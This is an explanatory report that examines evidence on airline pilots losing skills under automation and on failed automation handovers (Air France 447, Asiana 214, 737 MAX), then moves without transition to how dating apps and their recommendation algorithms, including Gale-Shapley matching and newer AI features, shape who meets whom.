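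Pilots returning to work after a long absence seem to recover in a similar order. *The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* reports that they had expected manual flying to be their worst problem but regained it quickly. Knowledge, procedures, situational awareness and workload management took longer. General Aviation News' *Use it or lose it* (2021) reports that Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found a 50% increase in pilot errors after the airline shutdown of 2020. Both findings reflect time away from flying rather than time with an autopilot.

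### What eight pilots per group can show

Studies in this field often use small samples because realistic simulators are expensive to use. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), John Hansman of MIT defends Casner's sample of 16 on these grounds. But with eight pilots in a group, only very large differences can be distinguished from chance. Suppose that four of eight absent pilots make a mistake and none of eight current pilots do. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 8% of the time.

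Eight pilots are also too few to show that a skill has survived. Even if all eight land safely, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence limit. If all 24 pilots land safely, the limit is about 12%.

The three pilots who forgot the flight director all belonged to the group that had been away longest. If absence made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 36 times. That is suggestive, but the researchers looked at dozens of behaviours, so a few such coincidences are likely. Lubold and colleagues treat their statistics as secondary to the interviews. They calculated that they needed 32 pilots, but even that many would have been too few to detect modest differences, because the calculation assumed an effect more than three times their own threshold for a large one.

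Another problem is that age could account for some of the slowness that the researchers attribute to absence. The current pilots averaged 58 years old in the Airbus and 48 in the Boeing, while those away longest averaged about 65 in both.

Eleven pilots returned five months later, none of them from the current group. They took longer to review the flight plan, and one had to abandon a landing because he had not set the flaps in time. But four of the six who had got the holding pattern wrong in the first test now got it right, probably because they remembered it.

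One result from this second round is doubtful. A controller asked the pilots to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes, and three of the five who agreed reportedly miscalculated the required rate of climb. Lubold and colleagues give the correct rate as 1,666 feet per minute, based on a climb of 5,000 feet. But the climb was 6,000 feet, which requires 2,000 feet per minute. If the researchers marked the pilots' answers against the wrong figure, they may have counted correct answers as errors.

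### How well pilots and airlines judge these skills

Pilots may not notice that their skills have slipped. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for the American airline transport pilot certificate. Any pilot who held this certificate must once have met that standard, so the study has a rough baseline that the other experiments lack.

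The US Inspector General cited the study in the 2016 audit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying?* quotes the audit's finding that 80% of the 30 pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have had the flight director on, and Casner and colleagues suspect that hand flying with it on is not enough to keep scanning sharp. The pilots may also have overestimated how much they flew by hand.

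Some of the Honeywell pilots also described their actions inaccurately. One who had been away for over a year realised that he "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Private pilots also seem to underestimate how much practice they need. In research reported by General Aviation News (2026), most thought 36 to 50 hours of flying a year was enough to stay proficient. Earlier work had put the figure for slow flight, a manoeuvre close to the stall, at 51 hours. These findings concern hours in light aircraft, not the use of automation.

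Airlines may not know how well their pilots fly by hand either, as 30% of those in IDT's 2025 survey admitted. Halldale gives the number of airlines surveyed as both 22 and 23, but the percentages fit 23 better, since seven out of 23 is 30%. Every European airline said that it knew how well its pilots flew by hand, though Advani questioned some of these answers because safety departments, not training departments, monitor the pilots. Only 17% of the airlines, or about four, confined manual flying training to simulators. One respondent said that less experienced pilots practised manual flying less than experienced ones.

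### Why some studies find control intact and others find it eroded

Much of the disagreement about hand flying comes from how researchers measured it. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. If a pilot's usual speed error grows from 3 knots to 7, the pilot has become less precise but is still within Casner's 10-knot limit. Casner and colleagues cite a 2010 paper from Ebbatson's project to support their view that pilots are merely rusty, but Ebbatson concluded that the results supported concerns about a loss of skill.

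The studies also compared pilots with different amounts of practice. Casner's pilots flew the 747, a long-haul aircraft, so they probably resembled the long-haul group, which did worse in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment. Casner had no short-haul pilots to compare them with and so could not have detected a decline that all 16 shared.

Task difficulty also matters. Casner's pilots missed their assigned speeds at the highest rate during the missed approach, where a lot happens quickly. The Honeywell pilots had no equipment failures and could use the autopilot and flight director throughout, so their stable landings are weak evidence about how they would fly on raw data.

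Experiments test these skills separately, but a real flight can require all of them within a minute or two. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly by hand to East Midlands airport in England, in fairly good weather. They had not selected the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was soon slightly too high. They noticed, switched the flight director off and continued on raw data, with enough distance left to correct the error. But the pilot could not hold a steady path and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily with its nose high, and its tail struck the runway.

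## What happens when automation hands a flight back to the pilots?

The crew at East Midlands chose to fly by hand, but automation can also stop by itself, often because a sensor has failed. The pilots then have to take over and may have only seconds to work out what is wrong. Poor flying is only one of the ways this can go wrong.

### The steps of resuming control

Resuming control takes five steps:

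1. noticing that the automation has stopped or is doing something different;
2. working out the aircraft's state, such as its speed, height and attitude;
3. knowing which automatic functions are still active;
4. choosing an action;
5. carrying it out.

An error at one step usually spoils the later ones. A pilot who wrongly thinks the aircraft is too fast will choose the wrong action, and may then carry it out perfectly. For some emergencies, pilots therefore memorize short sequences of actions, called memory items, to perform immediately. These steady the aircraft and leave most of the diagnosis for later.

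In a 2012 report, the BEA, France's air accident investigator, described the conditions for a successful handover to the pilots. The signs of trouble must be strong enough to interrupt what the crew are doing, and the crew must believe them. The crew must also have practised the memory items, the emergency steps done without a checklist, until they are automatic. Nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different action.

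Pilots may not even notice the warning that automation needs their attention. British investigators examined data from more than 2,300 flights and found that an autothrottle warning had lasted more than nine seconds on 2.5% of them. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) presents this as a sign that the pilots had not noticed the warning, though some may have noticed it and been too busy to cancel it. The FAA later ordered a better warning for the Boeing 737.

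### Air France 447: a failure to work out the aircraft's state

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain had left two co-pilots in the cockpit while he rested. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the pilot monitoring him had 6,547. The BEA reconstructed the timeline from the flight recorders.

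| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, followed by the autothrust. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | One speed display becomes correct again. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
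| Just after 2:11 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning soon stops |
| 2:12:02 | Both co-pilots say that they have no valid displays |
| 2:14:17 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

The sequence lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds, but the aircraft had left its safe flight envelope within the first minute. It had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly held it up.

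Both pilots noticed the disconnection at once, and it startled them. Startle is an involuntary reaction that briefly disrupts movement and thought after a sudden event. The BEA attributed the pilot's first abrupt pull on the sidestick to startle, his lack of practice at high altitude and the unfamiliar response of the controls. Startle does not so easily explain why he kept pulling. The BEA listed several possible reasons, including that he was carrying on with a plan to climb that he had made before the failure, but it could not determine which was right.

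The crew had much more trouble working out what was happening than noticing that something had happened. Each speed display was wrong for about a minute at most, but the crew received no message that the airspeed sensors disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have made the pilots afraid of flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and neither pilot mentioned the stall warning.

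The pilots also did not clearly understand which functions were still active. The flight computers had switched to a backup mode without the envelope protection that normally prevents a stall. The monitoring pilot read this out, but the pilot flying may have still believed that the aircraft could not stall. The flight director bars disappeared and came back several times, and just before the stall they indicated that he should climb.

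The stall warning was misleading too. The system discarded its measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

Air France had a memorized procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot at the controls of Air France 447 called for it. The BEA looked at seventeen other events in which crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the procedure either, and many of them thought the stall warning was wrong. They got through, apparently because they stayed close to their flight path. Air France 447 differed from those flights in its sustained climb.

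The crash is weaker evidence of deskilling than it may seem. Neither co-pilot had been trained at high altitude in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so they had little such skill to lose. They had practised stalls at low altitude in a simulator, knowing the warning was coming.

Cristian Mandu, an airline captain and doctoral researcher, has observed that pilots recover from startle much faster when they have a memory item to follow. Halldale's *The Missing Pillar* (2026) reports his proposal for a universal memory item, to cover the many emergencies that have none. Air France 447 supports making it universal, because a memory item for one failure helps only if startled pilots recognise that failure. The crew said aloud that they had lost their speed readings but did not connect this to the procedure for that failure.

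### Asiana 214: a failure to know what was still active

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor was monitoring him. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, the crew let the speed fall because the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control.

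The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But he had just set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then went into a mode called HOLD, in which it stays on but does not control speed. The display showed the change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

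This is mode confusion, in which a pilot expects the automation to do one thing while it is in a mode that does another. In an earlier case, in 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 descended in a mode that kept its engines at idle and crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people, according to Claims Journal.

The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on. With the autopilot off, this would have made the autothrottle control speed again, but only if both switches were off at the same moment. Slides from the NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation show that this never happened on this flight. The 777's manuals did not mention the practice.

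At 500 feet the speed was correct but falling, the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. When the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, the aircraft was flying at 110 knots instead of 137 and could no longer climb away.

The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. According to two NTSB investigators in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the crew were very busy and believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, which amounts to complacency. The pilot flying had also been pulling on the control column with a force of 15 to 20 pounds, because he had not trimmed the aircraft to relieve it, so the few pounds added when the speed dropped were hard to feel.

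He also believed that the autothrottle would "wake up" and add power if the aircraft became too slow. It would have done so if he had disconnected it, but not while it was on and in HOLD. According to an insider's account of the inquiry published by Informa Markets, the head of 777 training at a large American airline admitted that pilots there had not understood this well either. Accounts differ on what Asiana taught. The same article says that the pilot's ground instructor did not understand the exception, while Rosenkrans reports that one instructor remembered warning the pilot's class about it.

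Lost skill is a more plausible explanation for the Asiana crash than for Air France 447. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot lacked critical flying skills despite his experience. One of its investigators thought that the mental skills for managing a descent can fade when pilots rely on precise guidance, which fits the simulator experiments on navigation and diagnosis. But better handling would not have corrected the pilot's false belief about the autothrottle. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, did not consider the crew incompetent. According to the pilots' association AOPA, he thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do.

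### The 737 MAX: automation that did not let go

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews had to counter repeated commands from MCAS, software that Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines changed the plane's handling close to a stall. When the one sensor it was using indicated that the wing's angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the autopilot off, so pilots could not stop it by switching to manual flight.

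On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, found in its 2019 report that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain used the trim switches on his control wheel more than 20 times to counter MCAS, the automated system that was pushing the nose down. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived.

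On 10 March 2019, another sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. This crew used the cutout switches that disconnect the tail's electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft soon flew so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died about six minutes after take-off.

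The Lion Air crew could not have known which functions were active, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's agreement. Boeing expected pilots to treat a fault in MCAS as runaway trim, a failure they had trained for. But runaway trim is usually continuous, while MCAS stopped when the pilots corrected it and started again five seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and speed and altitude alerts. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not reproduced these alerts when it tested how pilots would react.

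Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots responding quickly. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, regulators' guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. After the earlier crash of Air France 447, the BEA likewise found that the official classification of lost airspeed as a "major" failure, a category below the most dangerous, relied on assumptions about pilots' behaviour that the accident did not bear out.

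One crew did cope with MCAS. The night before the Lion Air crash, different pilots faced the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta by hand. They did not record the stall warning or their use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

This shows that a crew could survive the fault, and the other two crews' performance did matter. The KNKT noted that Lion Air's first officer had trouble with memory items and checklists. When Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report, the American and French investigators objected that it neglected the crew's performance.

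Still, lost skill is a poor main explanation for the crashes. Pilots can't lose the skill of managing a system they have never heard of, and the Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them. The aircraft returned to service after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once per event and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. Better-trained pilots might have saved one or both flights, but the repaired design no longer depends on pilots saving the aircraft within seconds.

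### What the 2013 working group found

Three accidents can show how crews fail but not how often each kind of failure occurs. The broadest attempt to find out is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and researchers. The group drew on several kinds of evidence:

- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world;
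- 734 incident reports that American pilots and controllers had submitted from 2001 to 2007;
- observations of 9,155 ordinary flights by trained observers in the cockpit;
- interviews with 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

Investigators identified a manual handling error in more than 60% of the accidents. These errors tended to occur in accidents where pilots struggled to fly by hand after a period of automated control, where the crew coordinated badly, or where their training or understanding of the automation was inadequate. In some cases the pilots did not take over because they did not realise the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected.

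The group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of the accidents. In more than half, they were "out of the control loop", too far removed from the flying to take over when they had to. Some pilots said they lacked confidence in their own skills and felt more comfortable leaving the automation on.

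Mode selection errors appeared in 27% of the accidents. Some airlines had responded by having pilots call out every mode change, while others found this too burdensome. Observations of ordinary flights showed that correct call-outs did not fully protect crews from confusion. Crews who avoided it had thought ahead about what each selection would make the aircraft do. At San Francisco, a call-out might have drawn attention to the new mode, but the pilot would still have needed to know what it did.

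These findings are less direct evidence of deskilling than the percentages suggest. Nearly every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could provide direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect it. The group also chose accidents that involved flight path management, so its percentages do not apply to accidents in general. The numbers are small too, since a quarter of 26 accidents is only six or seven. The group took the causes from the original reports without reanalysing the data.

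The group's first finding was that pilots frequently prevent harm, and that the aviation system depends on it. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had programmed it. Pilots adapted to new instructions from controllers, bad weather, equipment faults and other people's mistakes, and hardly anyone recorded their successes.

### Why accident reports overstate human failure

Accident reports leave out nearly every flight on which the crew coped. Suppose automation fails on 10,000 flights, the pilots make a serious mistake on 500 of them, and two flights crash, both after such a mistake. Pilot error then appears in both accidents, even though crews made no serious mistake on 95% of the flights, and 498 of the 500 flights with a serious mistake did not crash.

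The working group's data show the same pattern. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the ordinary flights in the sample, or roughly 1,800 flights. Malfunctions appeared in only 15% of the accidents but in more than half of the major incidents, which the group regarded as cases where pilots had kept a fault from causing an accident. Many faults on ordinary flights are probably minor, so the figures do not show how often pilots handle serious failures successfully.

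Hindsight adds to the problem. Investigators listed the crew's late decision to abandon the landing among the causes of the Asiana crash. But on ordinary flights, crews in an unstable approach continued to a landing 97% of the time. Nearly all of these landings were uneventful, though in about one in ten the crew exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly too far along the runway. The Asiana crew's decision to continue was a mistake, but most crews make the same decision, and it appears in accident reports only when the landing fails.

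The working group gives several examples of successful recoveries. On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when a software fault let data from a broken motion sensor reach the flight computers and the autopilot. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2007 report, the aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed dropped from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning sounded. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle then added power, and he pulled the thrust levers back. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

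These pilots had no procedure for the fault, and their instruments had shown the aircraft approaching its upper and lower speed limits at the same time. Like the Air France crew, they faced contradictory information and a stall warning at high altitude, but the captain lowered the nose before he knew the cause. The flights also differed in that the 777's captain was at the controls. Still, the recovery shows that pilots can stabilise an aircraft without first knowing what has failed.

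### The 2026 warning about private flying

Private pilots often fly alone, so nobody else can notice a mode change or take over, though some light aircraft now have an emergency system that can land the plane by itself. In November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American group of officials and industry representatives, warned private pilots against relying too heavily on autopilots. It was concerned about controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle without realising the danger in time.

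In *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, Walsh (2026) reports a safety committee's estimate that about 40 controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents happen in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. More than 75% happen in daylight. The committee found that automation had contributed to some of the accidents, in both clear weather and cloud. Some light-aircraft autopilots cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain, so they will hold an altitude even if there is a hill ahead.

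As Bainbridge warned, an autopilot can also hide a developing problem, such as ice on the wings or one fuel tank emptying faster than the other. A pilot who then has to take over gets an aircraft that is already difficult to fly.

The published figures do not show how many of these accidents involved an autopilot. In the committee's study of 41 accidents, 11 pilots flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. Continuing into such conditions is a failure of judgement that can happen with or without an autopilot. The committee advises pilots to fly by hand regularly and to know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

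## How much do dating apps decide who meets whom?

Roughly three in ten recent American couples met through a dating site or app. The software picks whom users see, but users decide whom to like, answer and meet. Dating companies do not publish how often their rankings change who ends up together. The share of couples affected can be no higher than the share who met this way, and it is probably much lower.

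### How many couples met online

The best-known figures come from Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*. They asked a nationally representative sample of American adults to write about how they met their partner, then sorted the answers into categories. About 39% of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 met online, up from 22% in 2009 and 2% in 1995. For same-sex couples the figure was about 65%.

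Couples had most often met through friends since the Second World War, but the share who met that way fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017. Meeting online became more common than meeting through friends in about 2013. In the 2017 survey, nearly 90% of the heterosexual couples who met online had been strangers beforehand, and fewer than 4% had been brought together by a third person.

Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2023), in *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017*, surveyed the same people again, reaching 2,107 in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. A widely shared chart based on the later answers shows a sharp rise in meeting online. The Substack blog nuancepill examined the data behind the chart and found that the share first dropped to 23–24% after 2017, then jumped to 66% in 2020 and was 58% in 2021. Only about 37 respondents had met their partner in those two years, so the margin of error is about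 16 percentage points either way. The pandemic had also closed many of the places where couples would otherwise have met.

The same blog analysed a larger set of recent couples from the August 2022 American Perspectives Survey, which also used a nationally representative panel. About 28% of the 524 respondents who had met their partner in the previous five years had met through online dating, and the share barely changed over those five years. This is one blogger's tabulation, but it seems a better guide to recent couples than the chart.

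Different definitions may explain part of the gap between 28% and 39%. The 2022 survey covered dating sites and apps, while Rosenfeld and colleagues counted any meeting online, including on social media. A Swiss study that nuancepill cites separated dating services from other online meetings. About 25% of the heterosexual couples who met in 2017 and 2018 had met online: 10% on apps, 7% on dating websites and 7% elsewhere on the internet.

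Other published figures are much lower, usually because they cover all couples, including those who met before dating apps existed. In the American Perspectives Survey, for example, only 11% of people with a partner had met through online dating. In Britain, YouGov asked 1,882 people in July 2026 how they had met their current or most recent partner. According to Global Dating Insights' *YouGov* (2026), 11% had met on an app and another 5% on an older kind of dating site. The article's headline figure, that one in five British relationships began on apps, is true only for people in their thirties.

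The American survey firm SSRS (2026) measured use instead. In January 2026, 37% of adults had ever used a dating site or app and 6% were using one. Half of those who had used one had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there, which is about 18% of all adults. That is higher than the 11% above because it includes relationships that have ended.

In the widest comparison, *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries. Of these, 16% had met their partner online. Among those whose relationships began in 2010 or later, the share was 21%, ranging from 8% in Ghana to 48% in Poland. For 2023, the figures were 29% across all countries and 50% in the United States.

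These figures are probably too high, because Kowal and colleagues recruited people from a survey company's online panels. This excluded people without internet access, who are very unlikely to have met a partner online. The American figure for 2023 is especially uncertain, because the study had an average of about 133 people with partners per country, and only a few of them could have started their relationship in any one year.

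Surveys by wedding companies tend to give even higher shares because they cover only people who have recently become engaged or married, which leaves out the older couples who pull down the national average. Their respondents are often users of a wedding website rather than a random sample. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that heterosexual couples who meet online marry sooner, which also raises the share. If 30 of every 100 new couples met online, and half of those couples but only 40% of the others were engaged within three years, a survey of engaged couples would find 15 who met online and 28 who did not, a share of 35%.

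These numbers measure reliance on online dating, not how many people would have found a partner without it. Most recent heterosexual couples still met in other ways, so heterosexual people clearly have alternatives. People looking for a same-sex partner may have fewer, because they can't assume that most people they meet are possible partners.

### What the software picks and what the user picks

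A dating app first narrows the pool with filters such as age and distance. Hinge, which belongs to Match Group, says that most preferences only guide its selection, but that users can mark some as dealbreakers, and that it shows two people to each other only if both satisfy the other's dealbreakers. If a user answers "prefer not to say" about having children, for example, the app hides them from everyone with a dealbreaker on that subject. Free users can set fewer preferences than subscribers.

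The software then puts the remaining people in order. Hinge's *Discover Feed* explains that users like or skip the profiles one by one and can't search for a specific person. They can change their filters but not the order.

The order in which a dating app shows profiles matters most when the pool is large, as in a big city. Suppose 5,000 people fit a user's filters and the user looks at 50 profiles a day for 30 days. The user sees 1,500 people, likes one in 20 of them, or 75, and turns down the other 1,425. The remaining 3,500 never appear. The software determines which people are left out, though a random order would leave out just as many. In a small town, the user may reach the end of the list, and then the order hardly matters.

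To rank people, the software learns from what users do. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds users with similar tastes. If two users have liked many of the same profiles, the software shows each of them more of the profiles the other liked. This doesn't require data on what the profiles have in common.

Because dating apps learn from behaviour, what users do can outweigh what they say they want. 365 Retail, a trade site, gives the example of someone who asks for a quiet partner but keeps liking loud profiles, and so gets more loud ones. New users have no history, so their first recommendations are closer to guesses. Hinge advises users against liking nearly everyone or hardly anyone, since either habit gives the system little to learn from. It also warns that if users skip a profile too quickly, the system may infer that they are not interested in similar people.

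The software can only learn from the profiles it has shown. If it wrongly infers early on that a user dislikes a certain type of person and stops showing such profiles, the user gets few chances to correct the mistake.

### Predicting whether two people will like each other

Recommending a partner requires predicting whether each person will like the other, while recommending a film requires predicting only whether the viewer will like it. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore call partner recommendation a more difficult, two-way matching problem. Software that makes both predictions is called a reciprocal, or two-sided, recommender.

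Suppose the software estimates that A would like B with a probability of 0.8, but that B would like A with a probability of only 0.1. It has to combine these into one score, and there are several ways to do so:

- The arithmetic mean is (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45.
- The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.18. It stays much closer to the lower number.
- The product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. This is the chance that both like each other, if the two decisions are independent.

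The choice of formula changes whom A sees first. The table adds two other people, C and D.

| Pair | First likes second | Second likes first | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Chance of a mutual like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Ranking the people on A's list by the chance of a mutual like gives the order C, B, D. The arithmetic mean puts B first, although A is twice as likely to match with C. The harmonic mean puts C first but ranks D ahead of B, even though A and B are twice as likely to like each other as A and D are. A designer might accept this to avoid showing B many profiles that B will almost certainly skip.

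A's and B's decisions may not be independent. The chance of a mutual like could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, since it can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities that one likes the other. It may also change if the app tells B that A has already sent a like.

Hinge has not published its formula. In 2024 its founder Justin McLeod, then its chief executive, said that the app tracks whom users like and who likes them back, and gives the two equal weight. According to *Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'* (Ventresca, 2024), he also said that a separate feed called Standouts gives more weight to whether the user will like the person than to whether the person will like the user back. To contact someone in Standouts, users had to send a "Rose". They got one free each week and could buy three more for about $10. Hinge therefore ranked people in at least two ways,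 and earned part of its income from the one that gave less weight to whether interest was mutual.

### Gale and Shapley's matching procedure

If the software scores each pair separately, it may recommend the same few popular people to everybody. The economists David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure in 1962 that avoids this by giving each person only one partner. It produces a stable match, meaning that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their own partners.

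Suppose three women and three men rank each other as follows.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Paul | Ravi | Sam |
| Nina | Ravi | Paul | Sam |
| Olga | Paul | Sam | Ravi |
| Paul | Nina | Maya | Olga |
| Ravi | Maya | Nina | Olga |
| Sam | Maya | Nina | Olga |

One side proposes and the other side holds on to the best offer so far. If the women propose, it takes two rounds:

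1. Maya and Olga propose to Paul, and Nina proposes to Ravi. Paul prefers Maya, so he keeps her for now and rejects Olga. Ravi keeps Nina.
2. Olga proposes to her second choice, Sam, who has no other offer and keeps her.

The pairs are Maya and Paul, Nina and Ravi, and Olga and Sam. Olga would rather have Paul, but he prefers Maya. Sam would rather have Maya or Nina, but each already has her first choice. If a matchmaker instead put Olga with Paul and Maya with Sam, the match would be unstable, because Maya and Paul would both want to leave their partners for each other.

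The procedure always ends in a stable match. If a woman prefers some man to her final partner, she must already have proposed to him and been rejected for someone he liked better. The men only switch to partners they prefer, so he still has someone he prefers to her.

The result depends on which side proposes. If the men propose in this example, Paul gets Nina and Ravi gets Maya, their first choices, while Maya and Nina drop to their second choices. Sam still ends up with Olga. Both results are stable, but Gale and Shapley's procedure always gives the proposing side the best partners it could have in any stable match.

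"Stable" here doesn't mean that a relationship will last. Sam's match is stable although Olga is his last choice. Dating app users also don't rank everyone in the pool, so the software has to estimate their preferences, and the match can be only as good as those estimates. The procedure also needs two separate groups. Among gay men, for instance, anyone could pair with anyone, and a stable match may not exist. Suppose X most wants Y, Y most wants Z, Z most wants X, and all three put W last. Whoever is paired with W would rather be with one of the other two, who would also prefer him to his current partner.

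Hinge has disclosed that it used some form of the Gale-Shapley procedure, but little more. In 2018 it introduced Most Compatible, a daily recommendation that combined machine learning with Gale-Shapley, according to Engadget's *Hinge uses AI to suggest a 'most compatible' date every day* (2018). Logan Ury, Hinge's director of relationship science, later said in Punkee's *Hinge Has Revealed How Their ‘Most Compatible’ Actually Works* that each day the feature paired two users who were likely to be interested in each other. Bustle described Hinge's system as "partially modeled after" Gale-Shapley, and Ventresca called it a variation in a 2024 article.

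Hinge's current explanations do not mention Gale-Shapley. In 2025 the company introduced a recommendation system based on deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Hinge's *What is Most Compatible* lists dealbreakers, recent activity and shared patterns of likes as the basis for the daily suggestion. Hinge may still use Gale-Shapley, but it has not explained which variation it used or who "proposes" in it. Even if it does, Most Compatible suggests at most about one profile a day, which expires after 24 hours and which the user can skip.

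### What apps have handed to AI since 2025

Recommendation software has long used machine learning. Newer features take over some of what users did themselves, such as thinking of what to write or looking through profiles.

Hinge (2025) launched Convo Starters in the United States in December 2025 and in Britain two months later. When a user likes a photo or a written answer on someone's profile, the app may show up to three ideas for a first message. For a photo at a pasta restaurant, one idea might be to swap recipes. Users still have to write the message. According to Hinge's *What are Convo Starters*, the company sends the photos, written answers and pronouns on a profile to OpenAI, whose AI generates the ideas. Users can opt out, which also stops the app from generating ideas about their own profile.

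Hinge claims that 35% of users in early tests felt more confident about reaching out, and that likes with a comment are twice as likely to lead to a date. People probably comment more often when they are more interested or see a better prospect, so adding a comment does not necessarily double the chance of a date.

Grindr, an app mainly for gay men, has a subscription tier called Edge that uses AI to assess how compatible people's profiles are and recommend dates. Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, compares it to a concierge in Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026). Edge costs $120 a month, while most paid extras on dating apps cost $15 to $50. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription, so Edge's AI probably affects only a small share of them for now.

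Some new services drop swiping. On the app Known, Marie Lansley of San Francisco talked for about 15 minutes with an AI voice that asked about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later the app offered her one match, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) reports that the man was not her type and that she was reluctant to pay the $15 charge to meet him.

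Lansley could still refuse, just as she could skip a profile on Hinge. But the software had done much more of the choosing, because a user who gets one suggestion can only accept it or wait for the next, rather than compare dozens of people in a feed. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens' terms, the software has moved from listing options to recommending one.

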